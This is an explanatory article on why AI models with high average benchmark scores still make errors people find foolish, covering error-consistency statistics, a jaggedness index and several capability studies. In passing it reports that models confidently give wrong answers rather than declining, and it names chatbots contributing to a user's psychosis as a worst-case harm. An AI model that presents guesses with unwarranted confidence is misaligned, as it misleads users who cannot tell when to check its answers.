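# Uneven AI capability: how a system can outperform people on average and still make errors they find foolish

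## What an uneven capability profile is

A capability profile describes an AI system's performance on each task or ability separately, rather than as a single score. A profile is uneven, or jagged, when the system's strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from those of people. The leading language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have uneven profiles. They solve problems that most people could not begin, but sometimes fail questions that nearly anyone would answer correctly.

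Two results from late 2026 illustrate the range. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote to test AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the problems can take experts weeks. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the table of scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set, compared with 87.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The 97.6 percent figure is OpenAI's own, and it is the model's best score across all effort settings, which control how much computation the model uses per answer.

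The second result concerns much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Several models from more than one company failed both. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and under the strictest score a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across the variants and across repeated runs. The best model did so for 92.4 percent of the families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model with the FrontierMath score. It is a flagship product, and access costs $20 a month, according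 to OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

So a paid, current model made at least one error in about one in thirteen families of easy questions. The top five models all scored 100 percent when one success in several attempts was enough, and 96 to 98 percent on single tries, so they mostly lacked consistency, not ability. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that were hard for models, keeping a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The failure rate for easy questions in general is therefore presumably lower.

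The original GPT-6 Astra also has weak spots. It came first in ShellBench, a test of everyday chores involving things such as emails, calendars and receipts. But UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that it succeeded on all three identical runs for fewer than half of the tasks. Across the systems in that test, one chore went wrong 79.5 percent of the time because the system overlooked that somebody had to collect a child from school.

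### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between the units in those layers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the software repeatedly runs the model, picks one of the more likely tokens and adds it to the text. Since the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

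The weights start as random numbers, and pretraining, the first stage of training, gives them useful values. The model receives text from a very large collection of web pages, books and transcripts and has to predict the next token. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he..., where "deserved" should be probable and "grapes" very improbable. A separate program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Repeating this across the whole collection teaches the model grammar, many facts and a good deal of what looks like reasoning, but nothing in the procedure requires it to learn counting before calculus.

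A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of conversations and of instructions being followed. They also pay people to choose the better of its replies.

For mathematics and programming, developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check identifies which ones succeed, for example by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code against tests. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Because no human has to judge the attempts, developers can use the method on enormous numbers of problems, but only where an automatic check exists.

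### Benchmarks and human baselines

Most of what people know about a model's capability profile comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. One popular benchmark, GSM8K, consists of more than eight thousand primary-school math word problems. FrontierMath is a much harder math benchmark.

Benchmarks can contain errors. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from roughly 35 percent to about 72.5 percent, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Most likely, errors in the old answer key had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Epoch AI measured 13 percent for the older GPT-5 Pro on the uncorrected problems, so that score is not a fair baseline for measuring progress to 97.6 percent.

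Saying that a model is better or worse than people requires a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, is the number of actions that human solvers needed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than people on average. But the result depended on the harness, the software that feeds a model its task and carries out its actions. The model scored 99.9 percent with a harness that included OpenAI's own adaptations and 62.7 percent with the benchmark's neutral harness.

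The product tier matters too, because companies offer several models under one brand name. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes a reporter's test of several chatbots on South Korea's university entrance papers. A paid version of Claude answered all 46 mathematics questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got 32 right, though it gave only two wrong answers and left the other 12 unconfirmed. The chatbots had different settings and tools, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, it shows why a report of a silly mistake by "ChatGPT" means little unless readers know which model made it.

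### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

Researchers noticed before language models existed that the tasks that are hard for computers differ from those that are hard for people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others in the field had made similar remarks during the 1980s, and the observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

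Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and people now do both so well that they don't notice the work involved. He estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people still do it clumsily and with effort, and they mistake that effort for a measure of how hard the task is. The oldest skills, which feel effortless, should therefore be the hardest for engineers to copy.

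Some current evidence fits the argument. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 percent of the wrong answers in their test came from visual perception, and that extra computation per answer helped much less there than on text. But the test also includes families of questions about manipulating symbols by rule, following formatting instructions and doing simple sums. Each of these families grew out of a prompt that some model had failed, even though people have had little time to evolve any of these skills. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has raised a different doubt. He thinks the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and he denies that it can predict which ones will be easy or hard for machines.

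Moravec compared activities that have little in common, such as playing checkers and walking across a room. The word "jagged" came into use for a finer comparison, between tasks that look alike. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), which reports a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. After a first task to measure each consultant's starting level, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting.

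Some of the consultants had to develop an idea for a new shoe and plan its launch, a job that the researchers divided into 18 tasks and judged to be within GPT-4's abilities. On average, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 percent faster, and produced work that was more than 40 percent higher in quality. Other consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend a course of action in a business case. The researchers picked this case because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, and consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

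Dell'Acqua and colleagues described the limit of what AI can do as a jagged frontier because tasks of seemingly similar difficulty lie on both sides of it. A consultant could not tell which side a task was on by looking at it. The experiment is limited as evidence about AI systems alone because it measured people working with a model. The 19 points also reflect how readily the consultants accepted a bad answer. The experiment included only one task beyond the frontier, which the researchers had deliberately sought out, so it shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. Its percentages should not be applied to models newer than GPT-4, which have moved the frontier a long way.

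In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, used the term "jagged intelligence" for the odd fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with very simple ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The Decoder later reported that he saw the results on academic benchmarks as a new version of Moravec's paradox.

### Why the combination surprises people

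Karpathy contrasted the models with people, whose abilities tend to grow together from birth to adulthood. According to The Yale Review, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI systems.

This expectation comes from how people learn. Someone who can do calculus learned arithmetic first and still uses it daily, so passing a calculus exam is good evidence that they can do arithmetic. Schools and employers rely on this, and don't test whether an applicant with a mathematics degree can count. Experts do make elementary mistakes when they are tired or careless, but they can usually see the mistake once somebody points it out.

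Success on hard tasks is much weaker evidence of success on easy ones for a language model than for a person, because the model did not acquire its skills in the same order or in the same way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that these models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and he regards the problem as fundamental. The size of the gap has to be measured, and it varies from model to model.

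### Three separate claims

Discussions of uneven AI often conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that a system's average is above the human level. Supporting this claim requires scores on many tasks, a human baseline for each, and a way to combine the results. The FrontierMath score, though impressive, does not establish it because it covers a single field.

Another claim is that the system does worse than people on some tasks. Testing this requires comparing their scores on each task. The jaggedness index starts from these comparisons and measures how widely the system's scores vary relative to human performance. The system and people must be scored in the same way. Kelly and colleagues describe their tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, but the 92.4 percent comes from a rule that penalizes a single lapse in a long series. People also lapse when they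 answer the same kind of question repeatedly. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than a person at counting mugs therefore depends on how people score under the same rule.

The remaining claim, that the failures look foolish, is as much about the observer as the machine. People laugh when a chatbot advises someone to walk to the car wash and leave the car at home, even if it gives better practical advice than most of them overall, but they don't laugh when a model fails to prove a difficult theorem that a good mathematician could prove. Kelly and colleagues selected prompts for their test partly by this reaction. Each prompt had to be simple, relatable and have "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd given the model's other abilities. Because the prompts were chosen this way, the test is useful for finding foolish-looking errors but gives a poor estimate of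 how often a model makes them.

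## How a higher average coexists with foolish errors

A machine can make far fewer errors than a person and still make most of its errors on tasks the person would get right. Suppose a typical person and a machine attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and the person makes 200 errors while the machine makes 50.

These totals don't show which tasks each of them fails. If their errors are unrelated, the machine fails 5 percent of the 800 tasks that the person solves, which is 40, and 5 percent of the 200 that the person fails, which is 10. In that case, the machine solves 190 tasks that the person fails. It is well ahead overall, but 40 of its 50 errors, or 80 percent, are on tasks that the person can do.

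That 80 percent is the person's own score. If errors are unrelated, the tasks the machine fails are like a random sample of all the tasks, so the person can solve about 80 percent of them. A better machine makes fewer errors, but the person can still solve the same share of the tasks it fails. At 99 percent accuracy, the machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 tasks, and the person can do about 8 of those 10. Someone who sees only the machine's mistakes, for example in screenshots shared online, would notice no change in how foolish they are.

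The machine's 50 failures can also all be among the person's 200. The machine then solves everything the person solves and another 150 tasks, so none of its errors looks foolish to that person. At the other extreme, the two have no errors in common, and the person solves all 50 tasks that the machine fails. The averages are 95 and 80 percent in all of these cases.

| Of 1,000 tasks | Unrelated errors | Nested errors | No shared errors |
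|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 800 | 750 |
| Only the person right | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Only the machine right | 190 | 150 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 | 0 |

### Counting the truly foolish errors

Only some of the 40 errors in the unrelated case are foolish, because someone who scores 80 percent will solve some tasks that many other people fail. An error is foolish only if nearly everyone solves the task, so those tasks must be counted separately. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 tasks are that easy and that the person solves all of them. The machine fails 25 of these and 15 of the 300 harder tasks that the person also solved, so 25 of the 40 errors are foolish. The count depends on how many easy tasks there are and how often the machine fails them, which can't be worked out from its average score.

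*The Shared Word* (Van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested people and language models on Dutch puzzles in which three clues all point to one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to *advocaat*. Native speakers, three per puzzle, answered the 200 test puzzles correctly 54.0 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, scored 88.8 percent at its highest reasoning setting.

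All three people solved 57 of the puzzles, and on these the model scored 95.3 percent. On the 43 puzzles that none of them solved, it scored 72.5 percent. The published scores imply that about 12 percent of the model's errors fell on the 57 puzzles that everyone solved, compared with the 28.5 percent expected if its errors were unrelated to people's. On the puzzles that the model missed, the human answers were right about 29 percent of the time, well below their overall 54 percent. The pattern therefore lies between the unrelated and nested cases, since the model made more errors where people struggled but still made some where they did not. Three correct answers are weak evidence that nearly everyone would solve a puzzle, so the number of truly foolish errors is probably even smaller.

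### Error consistency

Researchers measure where a pair of answerers falls between these patterns with error consistency, which they write as the Greek letter kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of tasks that the two answerers both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be, given their accuracies, if their errors were unrelated. Correcting for expected agreement matters because accurate answerers agree on most tasks even when their errors are unrelated. Two answerers that are each 95 percent accurate would then agree on 90.5 percent of tasks.

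For the person and the machine in the example, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. In the unrelated case they agree on 770 of the 1,000 tasks, so kappa is 0. In the nested case they agree on 850, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.77) / 0.23, or about 0.35. With no shared errors they agree on 750, and kappa is about −0.09.

Perfectly nested errors score only 0.35 on a scale that goes up to 1 because the machine solves 150 tasks that the person fails, and the formula counts each of these as a disagreement. Kappa can reach 1 only if both fail exactly the same tasks, which requires equal accuracy. A low kappa between people and a much stronger machine therefore doesn't prove that the machine makes strange errors. In the Dutch test, kappa works out at roughly 0.12, but it could not exceed about 0.26 given the two accuracies.

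Social scientists and doctors have long used this formula, under the name Cohen's kappa, to check how far two raters agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it to test whether people and image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures. They argued that two systems with the same strategy should find the same items hard, and that equal accuracy alone does not show that they do. But matching errors do not prove that two systems use the same strategy, because two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list.

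### What comparisons with people have found

In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people and networks named the object in pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. Kappa, which measures how far two observers' errors overlap beyond chance, averaged 0.331 between pairs of people. Between people and a standard network, ResNet-50, it was 0.068, barely above chance. ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system had a kappa of 0.711 with each other, which suggests that they shared weaknesses that people did not have.

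Later vision models come closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those in the models' training data, found values between 0.15 and 0.45. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on black silhouettes of objects, using existing answers from ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the 0.489 that pairs of people averaged with each other. All four were commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates are imprecise because the test used only 80 pictures, but the result shows that high accuracy and human-like errors can occur together, though in most of the accurate models they did not.

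Comparisons like these can make a machine look better than it is on tasks that people find hard. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), which tested video models on physical reasoning, reports that on the clips most people got wrong, people scored 30.7 percent and the model V-JEPA2 scored 50.4 percent. But the model's score was close to chance, so tossing a coin would have outscored people by about as much. The Dutch puzzles do not have this problem because the answer is a word that is not listed, so a guess is almost never right.

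Errors on written reasoning problems seem to overlap more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for something. People averaged 78.8 percent, close to the typical person in the 1,000-task example. But on the problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, they scored 47.8 percent, which is below chance. They would have scored about 78.8 percent on those problems if their errors had been unrelated to R1's. So R1 mostly failed on problems that people, on average, also found hard.

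Models can also fail on items that most people get right. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles whose answers are words that meet certain spelling constraints. More than 80 percent of people found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", while models missed them over 92 percent of the time, although the words were clearly in their vocabulary. The overlap between AI and human errors depends heavily on the task, so no single kappa value describes AI errors in general.

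### Whether easy tasks are safe

Even if a machine makes more errors on hard tasks, users could rely on it for easy ones if it made no mistakes below some level of difficulty. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a level in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared how well several families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA, performed tasks with how difficult people consider those tasks.

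Universitat Politècnica de València's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* reports that the models studied were less accurate on tasks that people consider difficult but also made errors on simple ones. The researchers concluded that there is no "safe zone" in which users can trust a model to work perfectly. Newer models had improved mainly on difficult tasks, and they were more likely than older ones to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

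When a system improves only at harder tasks, its remaining errors look sillier because a larger share of them are foolish. Suppose that the machine in the example, with 25 foolish errors and 25 others, eliminates 15 of the others. Its accuracy rises from 95 to 96.5 percent, while the foolish share of its errors rises from 50 to 71 percent, even though it has not become worse at anything.

The models in the *Nature* paper are now old, and most did not reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues also collected examples of similar failures by early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples, which they describe as anecdotal, show that the problem persisted but not how often it occurred.

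Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, ran a more systematic test. They suspected that many apparent errors on easy benchmarks are really mistakes in the answer key. They took questions from fifteen older benchmarks, inspected every question that at least one of several models had got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures.

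On most of the cleaned tests, however, no model, including the reasoning models, got everything right. In one question, somebody stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the models had to say what got full of ink. Most of them, including the reasoning model o3-mini, got this wrong.

Longer reasoning usually helps, but it can also introduce errors. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested models on mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which they had error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. They looked at 204 questions that fewer than 60 percent of examinees had got wrong. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B failed 11 of these that it had solved without it, and GPT-OSS-120B failed 4. Many of those questions are too hard for a failure to count as foolish. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple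 Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a more striking example, in which models solved well-known puzzles but tended to fail versions that the researchers had made trivially easy.

Even the best models in Kelly and colleagues' November 2026 test made occasional errors on easy questions. That result can't be used to measure how much models have improved since 2024, because Zhou and colleagues used different tasks.

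### Why human errors are easier to anticipate

People make errors on easy tasks too, but others can often guess when. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that people tend to make errors at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who has not mastered calculus will probably get several calculus questions wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. Tiredness and distraction also cause errors, so casinos rotate their dealers and hospitals count surgical instruments after an operation.

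Language models spread their errors more evenly than people do, according to Schneier and Sanders, who say a model will be as confident when it claims that cabbages eat goats as when it gets a calculus question wrong. They also say it might be equally likely to make either error, which is too strong as a general description. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 27.5 percent of the Dutch puzzles that none of the three people solved and under 5 percent of those that all three solved. It still failed some of the easy puzzles, though, and a user has no obvious way of telling which easy questions a model will get wrong.

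The point about confidence has better support. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. The models recognised the hardest tasks as hard, but otherwise their ratings did little to predict whether they would succeed. In the Dutch test, 47 of the 79 wrong responses from the best person who attempted every puzzle were blanks, left because no answer seemed good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol left only 7 blanks among 28 responses initially marked wrong, and those were because it ran out of room to reason. A reader who gets a confident wrong word instead of a blank has no warning to look elsewhere.

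### When the average matters and when the worst case does

The average is a good guide when a user has many tasks, errors are about equally harmful and no single error is disastrous. The machine in the example then does a quarter as much damage as the person, whichever tasks it fails. The average is less reliable if foolish errors are more harmful, perhaps because nobody thought to guard against them. If the machine makes 25 foolish errors and 25 ordinary ones, and the person makes 200 ordinary ones, the machine does more damage than the person once a foolish error is more than seven times as harmful as an ordinary one.

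For other uses, the average is the wrong measure. The essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) points out that the best case matters most when one success is enough and answers are easy to check, as in the search for a mathematical proof. The worst case matters most when a single failure can do irreversible harm, such as when a chatbot contributes to a user's psychosis.

A model with a higher average can also be less dependable. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models still follow an instruction when its wording or details change slightly. Qwen3-14B had lower ordinary accuracy than the larger Qwen3-32B but scored higher on consistency across these variants. The smaller model is the better choice for someone who needs the same job done correctly every day, at least for that kind of task.

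Weak spots also matter more when tasks form a chain. *On Jaggedness* uses an "O-ring" model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which calculates a job's output by multiplying together the performance on each of its parts. Suppose a job has four steps that must all succeed. A machine succeeds at three of them 99 percent of the time and at the fourth 60 percent of the time, while a person succeeds at each 88 percent of the time. The machine has the higher average, 89 percent to 88, but it completes the whole job only 58 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the person. If the person takes over the fourth step, they complete the job together 85 percent of the time. An uneven machine can therefore be very valuable if someone knows where it is weak and can separate that step from the rest, but many jobs are too messy to divide this way.

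Another option is for a person to check the machine's work, and foolish errors are in principle the easiest to catch. In the nested case, the person could spot none of the machine's 50 errors. In the unrelated case, the person could spot up to 40, but would also get 190 tasks wrong that the machine got right. A reviewer who overrules the machine at every disagreement brings the score back down to 800. Review helps only if the reviewer can tell whose answer to trust when they disagree, and in practice people also differ in how closely they check.

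A second model is cheaper than a human reviewer but may miss more errors. In the video test, two models shared 41 percent of all the errors that either made, while a model and people shared 26 percent. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking one model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers. This should work well for occasional lapses, such as those of the leading models in Kelly and colleagues' test, but it would do little for a word that models miss more than 92 percent of the time.

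A system's worst performance can also be a misleading measure of progress. *On Jaggedness* argues that by the time a very uneven system matches people at its weakest task, it will be far beyond them on average. Someone who waits for the last foolish error to disappear before taking AI seriously would then notice its effects very late. But foolish errors are still the main concern when deciding whether to let the system do something irreversible without supervision.

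## How an uneven profile is measured

Error consistency shows whether a machine and a person fail on the same items, but not which abilities the machine is weak in or how uneven it is overall. Measuring those requires comparing scores from different tasks, and raw scores are hard to compare because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, 70% could be a poor result on a spelling test but an excellent one on a physics exam.

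In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) proposed a common scale for such scores and a single number, the jaggedness index, for how widely they vary. All nine authors worked at Google DeepMind, though they present the paper as their own opinion, not company policy.

### The jaggedness index step by step

An evaluator starts by choosing which abilities to test. They can use cognitive abilities from psychology, such as memory and reasoning, a manageable list of ten to twenty. Practical skills such as coding mean more to users, but the lists are very long. ESCO, a European classification, has about 14,000 skills. The evaluator can also use records of the tasks people give to AI systems, though these always lag behind the newest models.

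The choice of categories affects the result. If counting objects is a small part of a category called visual reasoning, a model can fail at counting and still score well in that category. Researchers also study some abilities far more than others. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,934 papers on language models by the abilities they studied. Over a fifth dealt with the meaning of language and about as many with reasoning, while six of the fourteen abilities each appeared in fewer than 2 percent of the papers. An evaluator who relies on existing tests will probably know some parts of a model's profile well and others hardly at all.

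Next, the evaluator chooses whether to compare the model with a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Data on ordinary adults are often easier to find, but experts are the better comparison for some purposes, such as judging whether a model's coding ability makes it a security risk. Because people are uneven too, the baseline is a group average rather than one person's score. Morris and colleagues count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the group's.

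The evaluator then converts each of the model's scores into human standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. The converted score is a z-score:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z-score of 0 means that the model matches the human average, and −1 means that it is one standard deviation below it.

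Models can do some things far better than any person, so some z-scores could be enormous, and one such score would outweigh the rest. The evaluator therefore clips the z-scores at a limit, C. If C is 3, any score above 3 counts as 3 and any score below −3 counts as −3. Morris and colleagues admit that this limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human level, such as the 99.9th percentile, which corresponds to a z-score of 3.1.

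Finally, the evaluator takes the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores, this time across tasks instead of people:

J = square root of the average of (z − average z)²

J is 0 if a model is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task. J reaches its maximum, C, when half the scores are at the ceiling and half are at the floor.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor Gemini 3 Pro, and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition exam with 15 questions. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples.

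| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | Its z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank in roughly the top 3 percent of people in mathematics and the bottom 16 percent at the puzzles. Its successor was slightly better at mathematics and much better at the puzzles, so the average across these two tests rose while J, the measure of unevenness, fell.

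### Testing the index

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, so adding a third task can change it greatly. If Gemini 3 Pro had also scored −3 on a third task, its J would have been 2.19 instead of 0.91. Morris and colleagues present their figures only to illustrate the method, and leave measuring real models to later research.

The two tests also use different human comparison groups. The mathematics baseline comes from competitors, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline comes from people in general. Most adults would get few or no AIME questions right, so compared with them, both models would probably reach the ceiling of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, making both models look more uneven.

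A test's maximum score also affects J. Full marks on AIME give a z-score of only 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro was already at 2.29. Its mathematics score could hardly rise, so nearly any further progress would have had to come from the puzzles and would have looked like smoothing. Full marks on ARC-AGI-1 give a z-score of 1.57. A model with perfect results on both tests would therefore have a J of about 0.47, even though neither test had shown a weakness.

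Clipping has a similar effect. Suppose a model has z-scores of 2, 2, 2 and −1 on four tasks, and its successor has 8, 5, 3 and 1. The successor is more uneven, because its lead over people ranges from small to very large, and without clipping J would rise from 1.30 to 2.59. With C set at 3, the successor's scores become 3, 3, 3 and 1, and J falls to 0.87 instead. Once a model passes the limit on every task, J is 0 however much its abilities differ. J can therefore fall because a model's weak scores have improved, or only because its strong scores have passed the limit.

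This matters more to someone comparing a model's abilities with each other than to someone worried about its weaknesses. But the index also works poorly on the very easy tasks where foolish errors occur, because people's scores on them have a tiny standard deviation. Suppose that people average 98 percent on a counting test with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model that scores 92 percent is three standard deviations below them and gets −3. A model that scores 20 percent is 39 standard deviations below them but also gets −3 after clipping. If every person gets everything right, the standard deviation is zero and the index is undefined.

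Morris and colleagues also mention using the median distance from the median score instead of the standard deviation. This measure is less affected by extreme scores, but it doesn't solve the problem, because it is also zero when more than half of the people get full marks.

The index works best for comparing successive models on a fixed set of tasks, with a suitable human group for each task and scores well below the maximum. It should appear next to the full list of z-scores, which shows where the weak points are. Users may still experience a different profile from the one developers measure, because some people write better prompts than others and a model with a calculator or a search engine has different weak points from the same model without one.

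### Profiles built on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its profile on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on ten broad abilities worth up to 10 points each.

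| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but the ten scores became slightly more uneven. Their standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points because GPT-5 reached the maximum in two abilities and still scored zero in long-term memory storage. That ability covers learning and retaining new information, such as remembering a user's correction and applying it unprompted in later sessions. GPT-5's weights, like those of other models, don't change while it is in use, so it starts each new conversation without what it learned in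 the last one unless other software supplies a record.

The profile shows weaknesses better than strengths. Each ability can score at most 10 points, the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult, so a model that matches such a person at mathematics gets the same score as one that is far better. Some low scores also reflect the product more than the model's thinking. For example, GPT-5 got only 3 points for speed, partly because it took a long time to answer in its reasoning mode.

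Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. They argue that workarounds, which they call "capability contortions," create an illusion of general ability. For example, a user can paste an entire set of documents into the prompt to make up for the model's inability to remember them from last week, and a search engine can make up for unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that pasting in documents is not the same as learning, and they expect it to fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. For a short job, though, a user may not care whether the model remembered something or read it again.

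*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores for the ten abilities also lets strength in one hide the absence of another. Simply multiplying the scores instead gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because both lack memory storage. That is hardly more informative, since it rates two very different models as equally incapable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a system with 90 percent overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. Their project page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old.

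In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues compared ability with a high jump in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres makes it possible to predict their next attempt, but knowing that they cleared 85 percent of their attempts is of little use without the heights of the bars. Most benchmarks report only the percentage of tasks a system completes correctly, so Prunty and colleagues set out to measure how difficult the tasks are as well.

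The researchers started with 18 abilities and described six levels of demand for each, from 0, where a task doesn't need the ability, to 5. Two language models then rated almost 20,000 existing test questions against these descriptions. The models' ratings didn't agree for two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped those. Many of the remaining 16 tended to be needed on the same questions, which made them hard to tell apart, so the researchers merged them into eight.

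The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each AI system's level on each of the eight abilities from its right and wrong answers. The model assumes that the chance of success depends on how far the system's abilities exceed what the question demands, and that the ability with the smallest margin matters most. To check the method, the researchers simulated 20 test-takers with known profiles. The estimated strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true ones. This shows that the method works if its assumptions hold, but not that real AI systems meet those assumptions.

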